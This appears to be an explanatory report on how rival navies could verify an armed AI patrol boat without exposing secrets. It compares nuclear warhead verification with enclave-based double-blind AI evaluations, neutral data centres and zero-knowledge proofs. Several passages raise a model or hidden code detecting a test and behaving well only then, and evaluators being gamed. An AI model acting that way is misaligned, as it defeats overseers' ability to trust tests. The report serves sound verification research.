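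### Nuclear tests of commercial AI models

The US National Nuclear Security Administration, which maintains the country's nuclear warheads, has tested Anthropic's models since 2024 to see whether they could help someone build a nuclear weapon. According to Anthropic's May 2025 report on its model Claude Opus 4, the agency shares only high-level metrics and guidance with the company, to protect nuclear secrets. Anthropic does not publish the results.

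In August 2025 the agency went further and gave Anthropic a list of signs that distinguish a worrying conversation about nuclear technology from a harmless one, written so that staff without clearances could read it. The list was detailed enough for Anthropic to build a filter that caught about 95 per cent of the harmful examples in a test on artificial conversations.

An auditor of the patrol boat would have to keep the owner's secrets from a hostile government, whereas the nuclear agency keeps its own knowledge from Anthropic, whose product it tests. Anthropic also has little reason to suspect the agency of inventing a result, and both work under American law. The tests show that technical staff can write a useful summary of classified findings, but they are poor evidence that a rival would believe one.

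### Obstacles in military work

Security clearance is an immediate problem for a military auditor. The United States normally grants clearances only to its own citizens, and under its arms export rules, showing a foreigner technical data on a weapon counts as an export that needs approval. A state can therefore most easily admit its own citizens as auditors, but its rival has the least reason to trust them.

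An auditor's other relationships matter too. METR partners with Britain's AI Security Institute, belongs to a US government consortium on AI safety and gives technical help to the European Union's AI Office. These ties are good credentials for reviewing an American company, but a Chinese or Russian navy would see METR as a Western organisation.

Governments can also compel disclosure. A 2017 Chinese law requires organisations and citizens to support state intelligence work, and American authorities can demand some records while forbidding the recipient to mention the demand. Even a well-meant demand could force the recipient to break a promise of secrecy. Mowshowitz has urged Congress to subpoena Anthropic for the full evidence behind METR's findings. A military auditor should expect similar pressure after any accident, so, like a neutral laboratory, it should hold as little information as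 possible.

Auditors are also targets for thieves. METR (2026) disclosed that attackers stole one of its access keys for public AI models in March, and in May tried to reach internal data through a connection METR had exposed by mistake. METR believes they obtained nothing sensitive, but it called both incidents near-misses. A small non-profit holding a navy's test results would face theft attempts by professional intelligence services.

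Another concern is the auditor's dependence on its client. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) concludes that it is not, because METR has too few people, Anthropic can withdraw its access at any time, and METR itself acknowledges that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies. Gyges doubts that METR could meet the legal standard of independence for accountants. This is a fair objection to treating METR as a regulator, although it does not explain why METR's reviews have been so critical. A more serious worry for military use is that METR conceded after its 2025 review that its practices would not stand up to a developer who was trying to game them, and rival states would have to assume that the owner of a military system is trying to do so.

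Changing who pays the auditor can make audits more honest. In the Indian state of Gujarat, factories used to choose and pay their own pollution auditors, who routinely reported emissions just under the legal limit when the true figure was higher. The economist Esther Duflo and colleagues ran a two-year experiment, published in 2013, that assigned some factories an auditor at random. A central fund paid these auditors, and other inspectors repeated some of their measurements. The randomly assigned auditors were about 80 per cent less likely to report falsely that a factory met the limit, and the factories they audited cut pollution.

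Two navies could easily copy the central fund by each paying half. Assigning auditors at random would be harder, because few organisations can test armed autonomous boats and most of those already work for a defence ministry. Repeating the measurements would also let more people see the boat.

### One auditor for each side

The owner and the rival could each choose an auditor, and a certificate would need both auditors' signatures. In the earlier example, if the rival thinks there is a 50 per cent chance that the owner's auditor would pass anything, a pass from that auditor leaves the rival 65 per cent sure of the boat. If it puts that chance at 2 per cent for its own auditor, a pass from that auditor makes it about 93 per cent sure. Nearly all the rival's reassurance comes from the auditor it chose. The owner's auditor mainly protects the owner, by challenging a false failure and watching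 what the other auditor takes away.

International arbitration already works similarly. Each party to a dispute typically appoints one arbitrator, and a third chairs the panel. In 2010 the arbitrator Albert Jan van den Berg reviewed about 150 investment cases and found 34 dissenting opinions, nearly all from the arbitrator appointed by the losing side. Paired auditors of the patrol boat would probably also favor the side that appointed them, so the rules should not depend on their good faith. One rule could be that a failure counts only if one auditor can reproduce it while the other watches. That would suit a timer that sticks after a particular signal, but it would be unfair to the rival if a real fault appears only once in 200 trials and is therefore hard to reproduce. For rare faults, the auditors would need to accept a complete recording of the original trial instead.

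The owner has to worry that an auditor its rival trusts may really be working for the rival. Choosing from an agreed pool of auditors, with each side able to veto candidates, would help, as with an international organisation's examiners, though few firms might qualify. The two sides could also divide the evidence. The rival's auditor would choose when to cut the link and would time the gun, while the owner's auditor, with full clearance, would examine the radio and the timer's code. The rival's auditor would then learn little more than a spectator on a nearby ship could. But it would have to rely on the owner's auditor to report whether hidden code detects the test and behaves well only then. If the rival insists on checking that too, the two sides could use a jointly approved program to examine the code without any human reading it, or let the rival's auditor see the timer's design and accept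 that the rival may learn it.

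## Measuring a secret object behind an information barrier

A machine could examine the evidence and show both navies only a verdict. Nuclear scientists have built such machines. From 1996 to 2002 the United States, Russia and the IAEA worked on one in the Trilateral Initiative.

Both countries had plutonium from dismantled weapons and wanted to show that it would not be used in new ones. Much of it was still in weapon parts, whose shape, mass and exact composition were secret. The IAEA (2001) wrote that the agency's conclusions had to be credible and independent, but that each state had to keep it from learning how the weapons worked. The Non-Proliferation Treaty required this secrecy, so neither state could have waived it.

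### Deciding what to measure

Shea's *The Trilateral Initiative* describes four levels of verification that the negotiators considered. The least ambitious covered only plutonium that its owners had already processed into a form that was no longer secret. The most ambitious would have followed warheads from the moment they came off their missiles. The negotiators chose to accept secret forms of plutonium without trying to establish that any object came from a warhead. Weapon-grade plutonium that had never been in a weapon could therefore pass. This mattered little, because the aim was to take weapon-grade plutonium out of military use, wherever it came from.

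The negotiators looked for a measurement that could not pick up any secrets, and found none. They decided instead to let the instruments measure the object fully and to put an information barrier around them, so that inspectors would see only whether it passed. The object had to have three properties, called attributes:

- It contains plutonium.
- It has less than one-tenth as much plutonium-240 as plutonium-239.
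- Its plutonium weighs more than an agreed minimum, which could differ from one storage site to another.

The ratio distinguishes weapon-grade plutonium from the kind that builds up in power reactors. Plutonium-240 releases stray neutrons that can set off a bomb's chain reaction too early, so weapon makers keep its share low. According to Shea, both countries' weapons met the limit of one-tenth, so a pass revealed nothing new about either country's designs.

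The negotiators also had to decide how many containers to measure. They aimed to detect the removal of about 1 per cent of the stock, a working rule they never formally adopted. If someone has emptied ten containers in a store of 1,000, inspectors must pick 258 at random to have a 95 per cent chance of including at least one of the ten.

### How the measurement works

*Attribute Verification Systems with Information Barriers for Classified Forms of Plutonium* (Langner, Hsue and colleagues, 2001) describes the design of the AVNG measuring system. Operators place a sealed container in a chamber between two kinds of detector and close the door. One detector records gamma rays. Each plutonium isotope emits gamma rays at its own set of energies, so the pattern shows whether plutonium is present and the ratio of its isotopes.

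The other detector counts neutrons. Plutonium-240 nuclei sometimes split on their own and release several neutrons at once, so the number that arrive together indicates how much plutonium-240 the container holds. In simplified form, leaving out other isotopes that emit neutrons,

total plutonium = mass of plutonium-240 ÷ plutonium-240's share of the total

Neither detector can measure the plutonium's mass by itself. Suppose the neutron counter finds 200 grams of plutonium-240. The total is about 3.1 kilograms if the gamma rays show that this isotope makes up 6.5 per cent of the plutonium, but only 1.1 kilograms if it makes up 18 per cent. A computer compares the results with the agreed thresholds, and a panel outside the barrier shows a green or red light for each attribute.

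The barrier surrounds the detectors and computers. Shielding blocks electromagnetic signals in both directions. The computers have no hard drives, run very simple software from read-only chips, and keep secret data only in memory that loses its contents when the power goes off. Operators can do little more than press a few switches, and the output channel carries data only one way. If anyone breaks into the system during a secret measurement, a separate device called the security watchdog cuts the power and erases the data. The power stays off until the operators take the system out of its secure mode.

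### Why each side might distrust the machine

The owner has to worry that the machine contains a hidden transmitter or stores readings for an inspector to collect later, while the inspector has to worry that the owner has rigged the machine. Physics World's *Nuclear inspection protocol inspired by game of marbles* gives the example of an owner tampering with the electronics so that harmless objects look like warheads.

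It is hard to address one worry without making the other worse. The inspector could learn a secret each time it looks inside the machine, but the owner's security service could alter the machine during any private check. According to Mayhew's *Verification Is Possible*, if the IAEA had supplied the equipment, American or Russian officials would have examined it by undisclosed methods, and the agency would then have had to make sure that they had not tampered with it. If they had rejected it, they might not have given a reason or even returned it.

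Cliff and colleagues report that such a review might have taken 18 months. The negotiators thought it would work better for the states to build several copies, so that the IAEA could take a sample away to examine and seal the rest.

Random choice makes this a real deterrent, though a limited one. Suppose the owner builds ten copies and rigs k of them. The inspectors pick one at random to use and three others to take apart. The chance that they use a rigged copy and find nothing wrong with the others is

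(k / 10) × C(10 − k, 3) / C(9, 3)

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. The owner does best by rigging two copies, which succeeds 13 per cent of the time but exposes the fraud 53 per cent of the time. Even if the inspectors took apart all nine of the other copies, an owner who had rigged only one would still have a one-in-ten chance of success. Inspectors therefore need many copies, and must sacrifice many of them. They must also be able to recognise a rigged part when they see one.

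Random choice does not protect against a flaw that every copy shares, so the two sides have a reason to design the machine together. American and Russian experts worked on the AVNG this way after the initiative ended. The United States paid for the final system and a Russian weapons laboratory built it (Smith and MacArthur 2019, *AVNG*). Luke (2010), in *AVNG as a Test Case for Cooperative Design*, reports that the experts met twice a year in the early stages, held monthly calls and exchanged messages freely. Luke, who works at the American weapons laboratory Livermore, concludes that adversaries can design such a system together if the task is narrow. But the project took much too long, and staff turnover slowed it further.

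Inspectors can also test the machine on unclassified plutonium whose mass and composition they know. The AVNG has an open mode for this, which displays the full measurements, as well as a secure mode, which shows only the lights. An inspector who sees correct readings in open mode still needs to know that the machine works the same way in secure mode. The engineers addressed this by using one computer to take the measurements and another to control the modes and monitor the doors, as Thron, MacArthur and colleagues explain in *AVNG Authentication Features*. Data can pass only from the first computer to the second, so the measuring computer receives no information about whether the object is secret.

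However, Langner and colleagues point out that inspectors can't verify a real weapon part as a reference item without learning its secrets, and that the unclassified test sources may be quite unlike the real objects. A machine could therefore work perfectly on every test source and still make mistakes on weapon parts.

### The demonstrations

American scientists demonstrated an early version at Los Alamos, a US weapons laboratory, in June 1999. Many experts from the Trilateral Initiative took part in a more demanding test there on 16 August 2000, although the test was not part of the Initiative. *The Fissile Material Transparency Technology Demonstration (FMTTD)* explains that the US Congress wanted assurance that plutonium going into a new Russian store came from dismantled weapons, while Russia regarded the plutonium's mass and composition as secret.

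The Americans measured a plutonium component from one of their nuclear weapons while a Russian delegation watched. They checked six attributes, adding the plutonium's age, its symmetry and the absence of oxide to the original three. They set the mass threshold at 500 grams because the United States had already disclosed that every plutonium core in its weapons contained at least that much. The system confirmed the declared characteristics.

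The Americans had first measured two unclassified sources in open mode. After measuring the weapon part, they measured one of these sources again in secure mode, and the Russians chose which one. The Americans also showed that the system shut down when someone tried to breach the barrier.

Both prototypes developed intermittent faults that appeared in secure mode but not in open mode, where engineers could have seen the diagnostic data. Langner and colleagues say that the engineers lost much time looking for the causes, and suggest giving the owner private access to error codes through a channel that cannot be used to tamper with the machine.

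The finished Russian machine was demonstrated in June 2009 at Sarov, a centre of Russian nuclear weapons work. *AVNG System Demonstration*, by Kondratov, Livke and colleagues, describes three days of tests. The American observers sat in a conference room outside the secure area, with a telephone link to the operators. They watched the morning's measurements on video in the afternoon.

The observers checked in several ways that the video was genuine. Each morning they handed over an object nobody could have predicted, such as an airline baggage tag, and looked for it in that day's recording. They telephoned to ask the operators to smile and wave at the camera. They also chose which plutonium source the operators would measure next, and asked them to run a calibration with an empty container, which failed, as it should have.

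The Russians had made four plutonium sources for these tests. One was meant to pass on all three attributes, another to fail only on mass, and a third to fail on both mass and isotopic ratio. An "imitator" gave off neutrons and gamma rays but contained no plutonium. The lights showed the correct result each time. The operators then filled in a groove that marked one container as unclassified, removed the external monitor and measured the container in secure mode. When they opened a door to the electronics in this mode, the computers shut down and the power went off.

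The fourth source was the hardest case. *Reference Material Manufacture and Certification for the AVNG*, by Livke, Hauck and colleagues, gives its ratio as 0.107, just over the limit of 0.1, and its mass as 2.006 kilograms, just over the threshold of 2. Kondratov and colleagues list no measurement of it during the three days, although the laboratory had tested the complete machine with reference sources beforehand. Small errors decide the result when an item is near a threshold. If the machine's typical error in measuring mass were 5 per cent (an invented figure), this source would get a green light for mass only slightly more than half the time. Negotiators should therefore set a threshold that correctly declared items pass by a wide margin.

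The demonstration is good evidence that the machine could measure test sources and respond to intrusion, but weaker evidence that an inspector could trust it with a secret object. The baggage tag showed that the video was new, but not what the electronics were doing. Thron and colleagues accept that such checks add confidence but never make it absolute. The IAEA, the intermediary, had left the project by then, so it never carried out the checks on which its verdict would have depended.

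### Why nobody put the system into use

The initiative ended for political reasons. Shea writes that Russia and the United States were close to a model verification agreement in November 2001, but the Bush and Putin administrations then halted the work. The Bush administration did not support a disarmament agenda from 2000 that included the initiative, and Putin's government was less interested than its predecessor. Cliff and colleagues add that Russia's representative at the IAEA tried and failed to get Moscow's permission to negotiate an agreement. A separate American–Russian deal on disposing of plutonium had also drawn attention away. In September 2002 the two governments declared the work a success and left each state to negotiate its own agreement with the IAEA, but those negotiations never took place.

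Agreement was harder to reach because the United States wanted to submit whole weapon parts, while Russia wanted to melt its own into two-kilogram balls first. The parties had also not settled who would pay, or when the agency could stop monitoring material as no longer usable in weapons. Mayhew reports an unofficial estimate of $10 million a year for the system, which is small for a nuclear programme, so cost is unlikely to have been decisive.

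The main technical problem was how the IAEA could trust the equipment. The project's working group reported in 2002 that it had "found no technical problem" that would prevent verification. But at a seminar described in VCDNP's *Results and Lessons from the Trilateral Initiative* (2014), Shea listed authentication of the equipment among the unresolved issues. The parties also had not agreed what to do about an unexpected result. A red light might mean that the owner had cheated, that the machine had failed or that the object was unusual, and the barrier would hide the data needed to tell which.

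Mayhew thinks more time would probably have resolved the outstanding issues. That may be right, since the experts carried on for years after their governments lost interest. But we can't tell from this history whether the remaining technical problem was solvable, because the politicians stopped the project before anyone had to solve it.

### Comparing warheads without recording the secret

An information barrier has to protect secret data because the detectors collect it. Glaser, Barak and Goldston's *A New Approach to Nuclear Warhead Verification Using a Zero-Knowledge Protocol* argues that barriers make inspection equipment more complex and harder for both sides to trust. They proposed comparing two warheads without recording the secret, and published the method in *Nature* as *A zero-knowledge protocol for nuclear warhead verification* (2014). A zero-knowledge proof shows that a statement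 is true without revealing anything else.

A game with marbles shows how to measure a secret object without revealing the secret. Alice has two cups with 37 marbles in each, and wants to convince Bob that the numbers are equal without telling him what they are. She secretly puts 63 marbles in each of two buckets. Bob chooses which cup to empty into which bucket, then counts 100 marbles in both. He learns that the cups held the same number of marbles, but nothing about what that number was.

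Suppose instead that the second cup holds only 30. Alice could put 63 marbles in one bucket and 70 in the other, and hope that Bob pairs them as she intends. If he swaps them, he counts 107 and 93. She has an even chance of escaping in each round, so after n rounds her chance is

(1/2)ⁿ

Five rounds reduce her chance of cheating undetected to about 3 per cent. When Bob catches her, he also learns that the cups differ by seven marbles, so cheating puts some of her secret at risk.

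For warheads, the owner secretly loads two sets of detectors with the "negative" of a neutron image of a genuine warhead. The inspector chooses which set goes behind the reference warhead and which goes behind the one under test. Neutrons passing through each warhead add the positive image. If the warheads match, every detector ends up with about the same count, so the image is blank.

The counts still vary by chance. Simulations that Glaser (2015) presented at Los Alamos used a maximum of 5,000 counts per detector. Random variation at that level is about √5,000, or 71 counts (1.4 per cent). A smaller difference would be hard to see in one detector, although it might show up across many.

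The 2014 results were calculations. In *A physical zero-knowledge object-comparison system for nuclear warhead verification* (2016), Philippe, Goldston and colleagues tested the idea on physical objects. Their detectors contained droplets that turn into bubbles when neutrons hit them, and used no electronics that someone could hack. The test confirmed that two objects were identical without revealing their shape or composition.

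Other groups have tried beams that distinguish isotopes. *Experimental demonstration of an isotope-sensitive warhead verification technique using nuclear resonance fluorescence* (2017) reports one such test. *A physically cryptographic warhead verification system using neutron induced nuclear resonances* describes another, in which neutrons pass through the object and a secret filter that the owner made. Inspectors can work out the combined mass of the object and filter, which is an upper limit on the object's mass. The researchers calculate that a filter containing one or two kilograms of weapon-grade plutonium would make this limit too high to be useful. None of these experiments used a real warhead.

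All these methods need a reference warhead that the inspectors already trust, because two identical fakes would also match. Inspectors might take the reference at random from a missile on duty, since a state is unlikely to arm its missiles with fakes, but they would then have to keep track of it until the test. *Homomorphic inference of deep neural networks for zero-knowledge verification of nuclear warheads* notes that decades of research have not produced an ideal method.

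### Plutonium and software compared

The table compares plutonium with the patrol boat's timer and with software that recognises ships.

| | Plutonium in a container | The boat's timer | Ship-recognition software |
|---|---|---|---|
| What testers measure | Radiation the material emits on its own | Delay between losing the link and cutting the power | Errors on recordings that the testers choose |
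| Where the threshold comes from | Isotopic ratio reflects how states make weapons; minimum mass is negotiable | Negotiation | Negotiation over both the error rate and the recordings |
| Change over time | Ratio shifts by less than 0.1 per cent in ten years | Parts wear out, and the owner can change the code | The owner can replace the model in minutes |
| Useful reference items | Plutonium of certified mass and composition | Timers with known delays and faults | Models with known error rates, but only on those recordings |
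| Ease of copying | Nobody can copy the material | Easy to build another | Copies take seconds |

Plutonium is well suited to measurement behind an information barrier because it emits the same radiation whoever measures it. Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, notes that uranium and plutonium are unusually easy to track because they are rare and radioactive. An AI model emits no such signal, so testers have to give it inputs and watch what it does.

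The threshold is also less natural for AI. The AVNG's mass limit was partly arbitrary, but an object either contained more than two kilograms of plutonium or it did not. Whether ship-recognition software meets a 1 per cent error limit depends partly on how many foggy recordings the testers include. An information barrier could protect the recordings and count the errors correctly, but it would not make them a representative sample.

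A model might behave differently under test, which plutonium cannot do. The AVNG's engineers only had to prevent the measuring computer from detecting whether an object was secret. An AI test would also have to prevent the model from detecting the test, which is much harder when the test setting differs from a real patrol.

Zero-knowledge comparison solves a part of the problem that is already fairly easy for software, because two parties can check whether files are identical by comparing short codes calculated from them. A match with a genuine reference is most of what an inspector wants to know about a warhead. For an AI system, a match shows only that the two copies will have the same flaws, so someone still has to establish that the reference copy is safe.

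Baker is more optimistic about AI verification, and argues that with enough preparation its main challenges could become as manageable as those in nuclear arms control. But that argument concerns rules for training models on large numbers of specialised chips, which inspectors can find and count. It gives less reason to be confident about how a weapon will behave in use.

The boat's timer is the best candidate for the nuclear approach. Engineers from both navies could design a shielded chamber containing a radio, the timer and a firing circuit. The chamber would run the 299 link-loss trials and show green only if the power went off in time in every trial. The inspectors could test the chamber with timers set to nine and eleven seconds, then use it to test timers picked at random from boats in service. The shielding would also keep the jamming signals secret.

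A red light would still be hard to interpret, as it was with the Los Alamos prototypes, because the timer or test equipment might have failed. The navies should therefore agree beforehand on a second series of trials in a different chamber and on a limit to the number of retests.

Ship-recognition software would need a different kind of barrier. The model, the recordings and the scoring program are all data, so the whole test could run inside a computer. The two navies would then have to trust that computer's chips and code.

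## Running the tests on computers that neither side can read

Cloud companies already rent out computers that keep data secret from the people who run them. The technology, called confidential computing, uses hardware features to keep data unreadable while the machine processes it and to prove to an outsider which program ran. If the two navies used such a machine, the intermediary would host a test and its staff would guard the room without seeing the patrol boat's files.

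### How the hardware proves what it ran

*Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) explains how two organisations that want to keep secrets from each other can share one computer. The manufacturer burns secret numbers into each chip, and the chip uses them to derive a private key for signing messages. The manufacturer also publishes a certificate for the matching public key, so anyone can check that a signature came from a genuine chip. When an enclave, a protected area of the machine, starts up, the chip creates a temporary key and encrypts everything in the enclave's working memory, so an operator who copies that memory gets only scrambled data.

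Both sides also need to check that the machine is running the right program, which they can do through a process called attestation. As each layer of software loads, the layer beneath it calculates a hash, a short code that changes if anyone alters the software. The chip signs a report listing the hashes, and each side compares them with the ones it expects. Each side also sends a random number for the chip to include in the report, so that nobody can pass off an old report as new. The source code should be open, and anyone who builds the software from it should get an identical copy, so that both sides can tell which program the hashes identify.

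In the textbook case, two millionaires want to know who is richer without revealing their bank balances. They agree on a short program that compares two numbers, reports which is larger and then deletes everything. Once the signed report shows that the enclave is running that program, each millionaire sends in their balance.

AI tests are harder because each side may also want to hide some of its code. Trask and colleagues suggest letting a side black out parts of its code, while the enclave ensures that the hidden parts use only basic mathematical operations from an approved list. None of those operations can send data out of the machine.

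### A test of the boat's simulation logs

Suppose the patrol boat's owner has simulated 30,000 link losses without a failure, enough to show a failure rate below 0.01 per cent in the simulated conditions. The rival has 500 jamming patterns that it doesn't want the owner to see. The test could go as follows:

1. Experts from both navies inspect the computer, seal it and keep it under watch. They read the test program and each rebuild it to find out what hash to expect.
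2. The computer starts up and sends both navies its signed report. Neither loads anything unless the hashes match.
3. The owner loads encrypted copies of the logs, the boat's control software and the simulator.
4. The rival loads its jamming patterns, also encrypted.
5. The program checks that all 30,000 logs are there, reruns every simulation and compares the results with the logs. It then tries the rival's patterns, mixed with others from the intermediary.
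6. The program releases a pass only if the gun stopped in time in every run. The chip signs the verdict together with the program's hash, both navies receive it at the same moment, and the computer erases the data.

The fifth step shows the computer's main advantage over human examiners. It can check every record from the navy's sea trials because nobody reads them, whereas an organisation using human examiners would have to read most of the file to be fairly sure of catching a few false records. If each simulation takes ten seconds on one processor, 64 processors can rerun all 30,000 in about 78 minutes. The engineers would have to build the simulator so that the same starting values always give the same result.

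Rerunning the simulations would expose a doctored log but not a poor simulator. The two navies should therefore agree on the simulator beforehand and compare its results with records from sea trials. They would also need to know that the boats run the same software that was tested.

The program also needs a "no verdict" result for a crash or an unreadable file, since a damaged file would otherwise make a boat look unsafe. But an owner that expected its boat to fail could then submit a damaged file on purpose, so the agreement should limit the number of attempts.

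### Two pilots with AI companies

In 2024, the UK AI Safety Institute (now the AI Security Institute) tried this kind of test with Anthropic and OpenMined, a non-profit that writes software for working with private data. According to Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues, in *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation*, Anthropic used GPT-2, an old public model, in place of its secret models. The institute used five rows from a biology dataset in place of its secret tests.

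A researcher wrote the test program using mock versions of the model and data, and staff at both organisations read and approved it. The real model and data were then encrypted and loaded into an enclave on an NVIDIA H100, an AI chip, in Microsoft's cloud. The researcher started the test and was the only person to receive the result. Neither organisation had to show the other its model or data, although the researcher could see the model's architecture (how its parts fit together).

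The process took 28 minutes and 3 seconds with everyone on a call. Moving the files, running the test and returning the result took only 71 seconds of that time.

The pilot did not test whether real secrets would stay protected, nor did it try a hidden architecture or a large model spread over many chips, where the timing of messages between chips might leak information. It studied how two organisations approve a computation, so it provides little evidence about whether an attacker could break in. OpenMined later conceded in *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* that the pilot had missed its central milestone because both files were public.

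On 27 August 2026, Google DeepMind announced a test that used real secrets. Isaac, Messing and Lum (2026) report in *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* that outside evaluators tested a commercial Gemini model without seeing its weights (the numbers it learned in training), while Google could not see the test prompts. AVERI, an institute that studies AI auditing, used unpublished prompts from the benchmark organisation MLCommons, and Singapore's AI Safety Institute used its own. Encryption slows the kind of hardware used for such tests by less than 5 per cent. NIST, the US standards agency, is working with OpenMined on confidential tests and plans to use the results in voluntary standards.

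The Google test had gaps that would matter greatly to a navy. Trask and colleagues acknowledge that some of Google's code was proprietary, so the evaluators could neither inspect all of it nor confine it to approved operations, which AVERI knew and accepted. Outsiders also couldn't rebuild the enclave's operating system exactly, and Google's own services signed and verified the report on what was running. Google owned the model, supplied the computer and vouched for what was running on it. AVERI may reasonably have thought that Google would not cheat to get hold of some prompts, but a rival navy could not assume the same of the boat's owner.

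The evaluators also read the model's answers, whereas the boat's owner would want only the verdict to leave the machine, because detailed answers could show how the boat recognises a valid signal. The pilot is good evidence that two organisations can put real secrets into one computer and get a useful result, but much weaker evidence that hostile states could do so.

### A neutral data centre

*Verification for International AI Governance*, from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, proposes an arrangement for rivals that uses two data centres. The first stays on its owner's territory. Both sides inspect its hardware and set up a "digital perimeter" so that no data can enter or leave unnoticed.

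While the owner's AI system trains or runs, the hardware produces cryptographic commitments, which the rival receives. A commitment is a short code, usually a hash, that fixes a file's content without revealing it, so that later changes can be detected. Confidential computing chips could produce these codes, as could purpose-built devices on the network cables, which might be easier for both sides to inspect.

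The second site is the neutral data centre. The owner sends its encrypted files there, and the computer recalculates the codes to confirm that these are the original files. It runs the rival's secret tests, gives both sides the result and deletes the data. For the patrol boat, this would stop the owner from editing the simulation logs after the runs.

A third state or an international institution would run the neutral data centre, preferably in a country close to neither rival. Both rivals would inspect and monitor it and share physical control, so that nothing could enter or leave unless both agreed. The system could also lock every outgoing file with a key from each side, so that neither could use a stolen copy alone. Having several centres in different countries would prevent any one host from winning concessions by threatening to close its site.

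Each side might also keep the right to wipe the computers' memory, or even destroy the machines, without asking the other. This would guard against a raid by the host or the rival, but either side could abuse it. An owner that expected to fail could wipe the memory just before the verdict, and a rival could do the same to block a pass. The agreement could treat a wipe by the owner as a failure to obtain the certificate, and let the owner reload its files after a wipe by the rival. Each side would keep copies of its own files at home, so a wipe would only delay the testing.

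#### Assessors who may send one bit

The proposal allows for human assessors when the automated tests are incomplete, give unclear results or prompt a challenge from the rival. They would work inside the neutral data centre and see only the material that the owner agreed to show them. For each judgement, an assessor could send one bit, a yes or no, to both sides. The proposal does not specify how to send it, but mentions flags that observers could watch from far outside the building.

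The limit on what assessors send does not cover what they remember, so one option in the proposal is to ban them from working for any state or major AI company for several years. In extreme cases, they might live and work for years at a site cut off from outside networks, though according to the proposal this would be unworkable in most situations. The proposal also says that people probably can't learn much from enormous files beyond what their software tells them. A human assessor would be more useful for something small, such as the boat's timer.

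Even yes-or-no answers can reveal precise information if the rival can ask enough questions. Ten answers can distinguish 2¹⁰, or 1,024, possibilities, so ten well-chosen questions would let the rival find the weakest signal that the boat accepts among about a thousand possible strengths.

#### Tests that spy on the owner

The rival could use its secret tests to gather intelligence. *Verification for International AI Governance* gives the example of a test that checks whether a military model recognises a particular camouflage pattern. The rival would learn from the result whether that camouflage works. But if the owner could read the tests first, it could prepare its system to pass them.

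The proposal includes several partial remedies. Assessors from neutral states could read the tests, or an open program could check that they match their declared purpose. The computer could also swap some of the secret test data for public data and check whether the test still behaves as its author said it would. None of these fully solves the problem, because somebody then has to verify the assessors and programs that do the checking.

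Simpler rules could achieve much of what the navies want. A test of the boat could consist only of signal strengths and times, in a fixed format with no room for other instructions. The program could give a single verdict on all 500 patterns, and the agreement could allow only one series of tests for each version of the boat's software.

#### What the proposal leaves unsolved

*Verification for International AI Governance* says that building a neutral data centre could start at once, but that the main technical barriers are security problems with no publicly known robust solution. Few institutions, if any, can withstand a sustained attack by the most capable states. Letting two rivals inspect and monitor the site makes it harder to secure. Cutting the centre off from all networks would help keep secrets in, but the monitoring equipment needs some way to send reports out.

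The scheme also works only for rules that software can check on digital files, and it can't by itself handle AI systems that use outside tools such as the internet. The boat's simulations meet these conditions because they run on shore. The scheme can check a gun firing at sea only through whatever record the boat brings home.

### Why rivals might distrust the chips

Confidential computing protects a customer if the computer's operator and the chip's manufacturer don't work together against that customer. Two companies can usually assume this, but China could not easily assume it about an American operator and manufacturer, since the US government has influence over both. A manufacturer that certified a false key could make a rigged machine look genuine, and so could anyone who stole the manufacturer's certification keys.

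The two states can't fully verify the computers by inspecting them. Advanced chips contain tens of billions of transistors in dozens of layers, and according to *Verification for International AI Governance*, there is no known way to examine one completely without destroying it. There is also no known way to prove that two such chips are identical, so taking one apart reveals little about another. Some of the lowest-level software is secret too. Trask and colleagues argue that this software is the same for every user, so an operator can't alter it to target one victim. That gives some reassurance about a dishonest operator, but not about a government that wanted a weakness in every copy.

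Researchers have repeatedly found flaws in earlier protected chips, and physical access makes attacks easier. NVIDIA does not intend the protection on its H100 generation to withstand sophisticated physical attacks. The machine therefore needs guards, seals and sensors as well as encryption. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) describes devices that would guarantee to both sides that only the final result leaves the machine, but states would still have to agree on how to make them.

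The navies could run the patrol boat's simulations on older, simpler processors that their engineers can examine or build together, though the test might take days instead of an hour. Testing a claim about ship recognition would probably still depend on chips that one side can't check.

### Proving the result without a trusted computer

A zero-knowledge proof could let the rival check a result without trusting the computer that produced it. The owner would first give the rival a cryptographic commitment to its model. The owner would then run the test on its own machines and produce a proof that the committed model gave the stated result. The rival could check the proof on its own computers without learning the model's weights.

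In simplified form, the owner's software turns the calculations into polynomials, expressions such as 3x² + 2x + 1. If the result is false, at least one polynomial differs from the one that the rules require. Two different polynomials of degree d can agree at no more than d points. If the checking software picks a point at random from q possibilities, then

chance of missing the difference ≤ d / q

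If d is a million and q is 2¹²⁴, this is about one in 2 × 10³¹. The software also mixes in random numbers so that no one can learn anything about the weights from the values it reveals.

The difficulty has been the computing time these proofs take. *zkComposer* (2026) measured an earlier system, zkGPT, which took 147.7 seconds to prove 64 tokens, or fragments of words. The model had generated them in less than a tenth of a second on the same machine, so the proof took about 1,560 times as long. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) measured another system, zkLLM, on a model with 7 billion weights, and proposed a much faster check. That check shows the other side some of the model's weights, so it would not suit a secret weapon.

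The computation needed to prove a model's output has fallen quickly. *Sable* (Solberg, 2026) presents a system that takes 41 to 50 times as long to prove a 32-billion-parameter model's output as it takes to compute it. The paper also describes Anthropic's FlashProve, which handles a model that uses about 16 billion of its 400.7 billion parameters for each token.

| System | Model | Time to make the proof | Hides the weights? |
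|---|---|---|---|
| zkGPT | About the size of GPT-2 | 147.7 seconds for 64 tokens | Yes |
| zkLLM | Llama-2, 7 billion parameters | 388.3 seconds for one run of the model | Yes |
| Sable | Qwen2.5, 32 billion parameters | 92.5 seconds for 4,096 tokens | No |
| FlashProve | Llama 4 Maverick, 400.7 billion parameters | About 9 seconds for each 1,024-token passage, in batches of 24 | Yes |

These times are not directly comparable, because the systems ran on different machines and prove different things. By default, a FlashProve proof checks only the one token that follows the passage, while a Sable proof covers a whole reply. Sable's proofs also leak a little information about the model, and Solberg estimates that about 20,000 of them would reveal secret weights.

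At Sable's rate, a test with 10,000 prompts of 1,000 tokens each would take about 63 hours on one graphics processor and cost about $156, a trivial expense for a navy. *Beyond Training* (2026), a review from September, concluded that such proofs still needed research. It noted that they had been demonstrated on small models and that none of the four vendors it examined sold a product. The November results have since gone beyond small models, but these systems are still research software.

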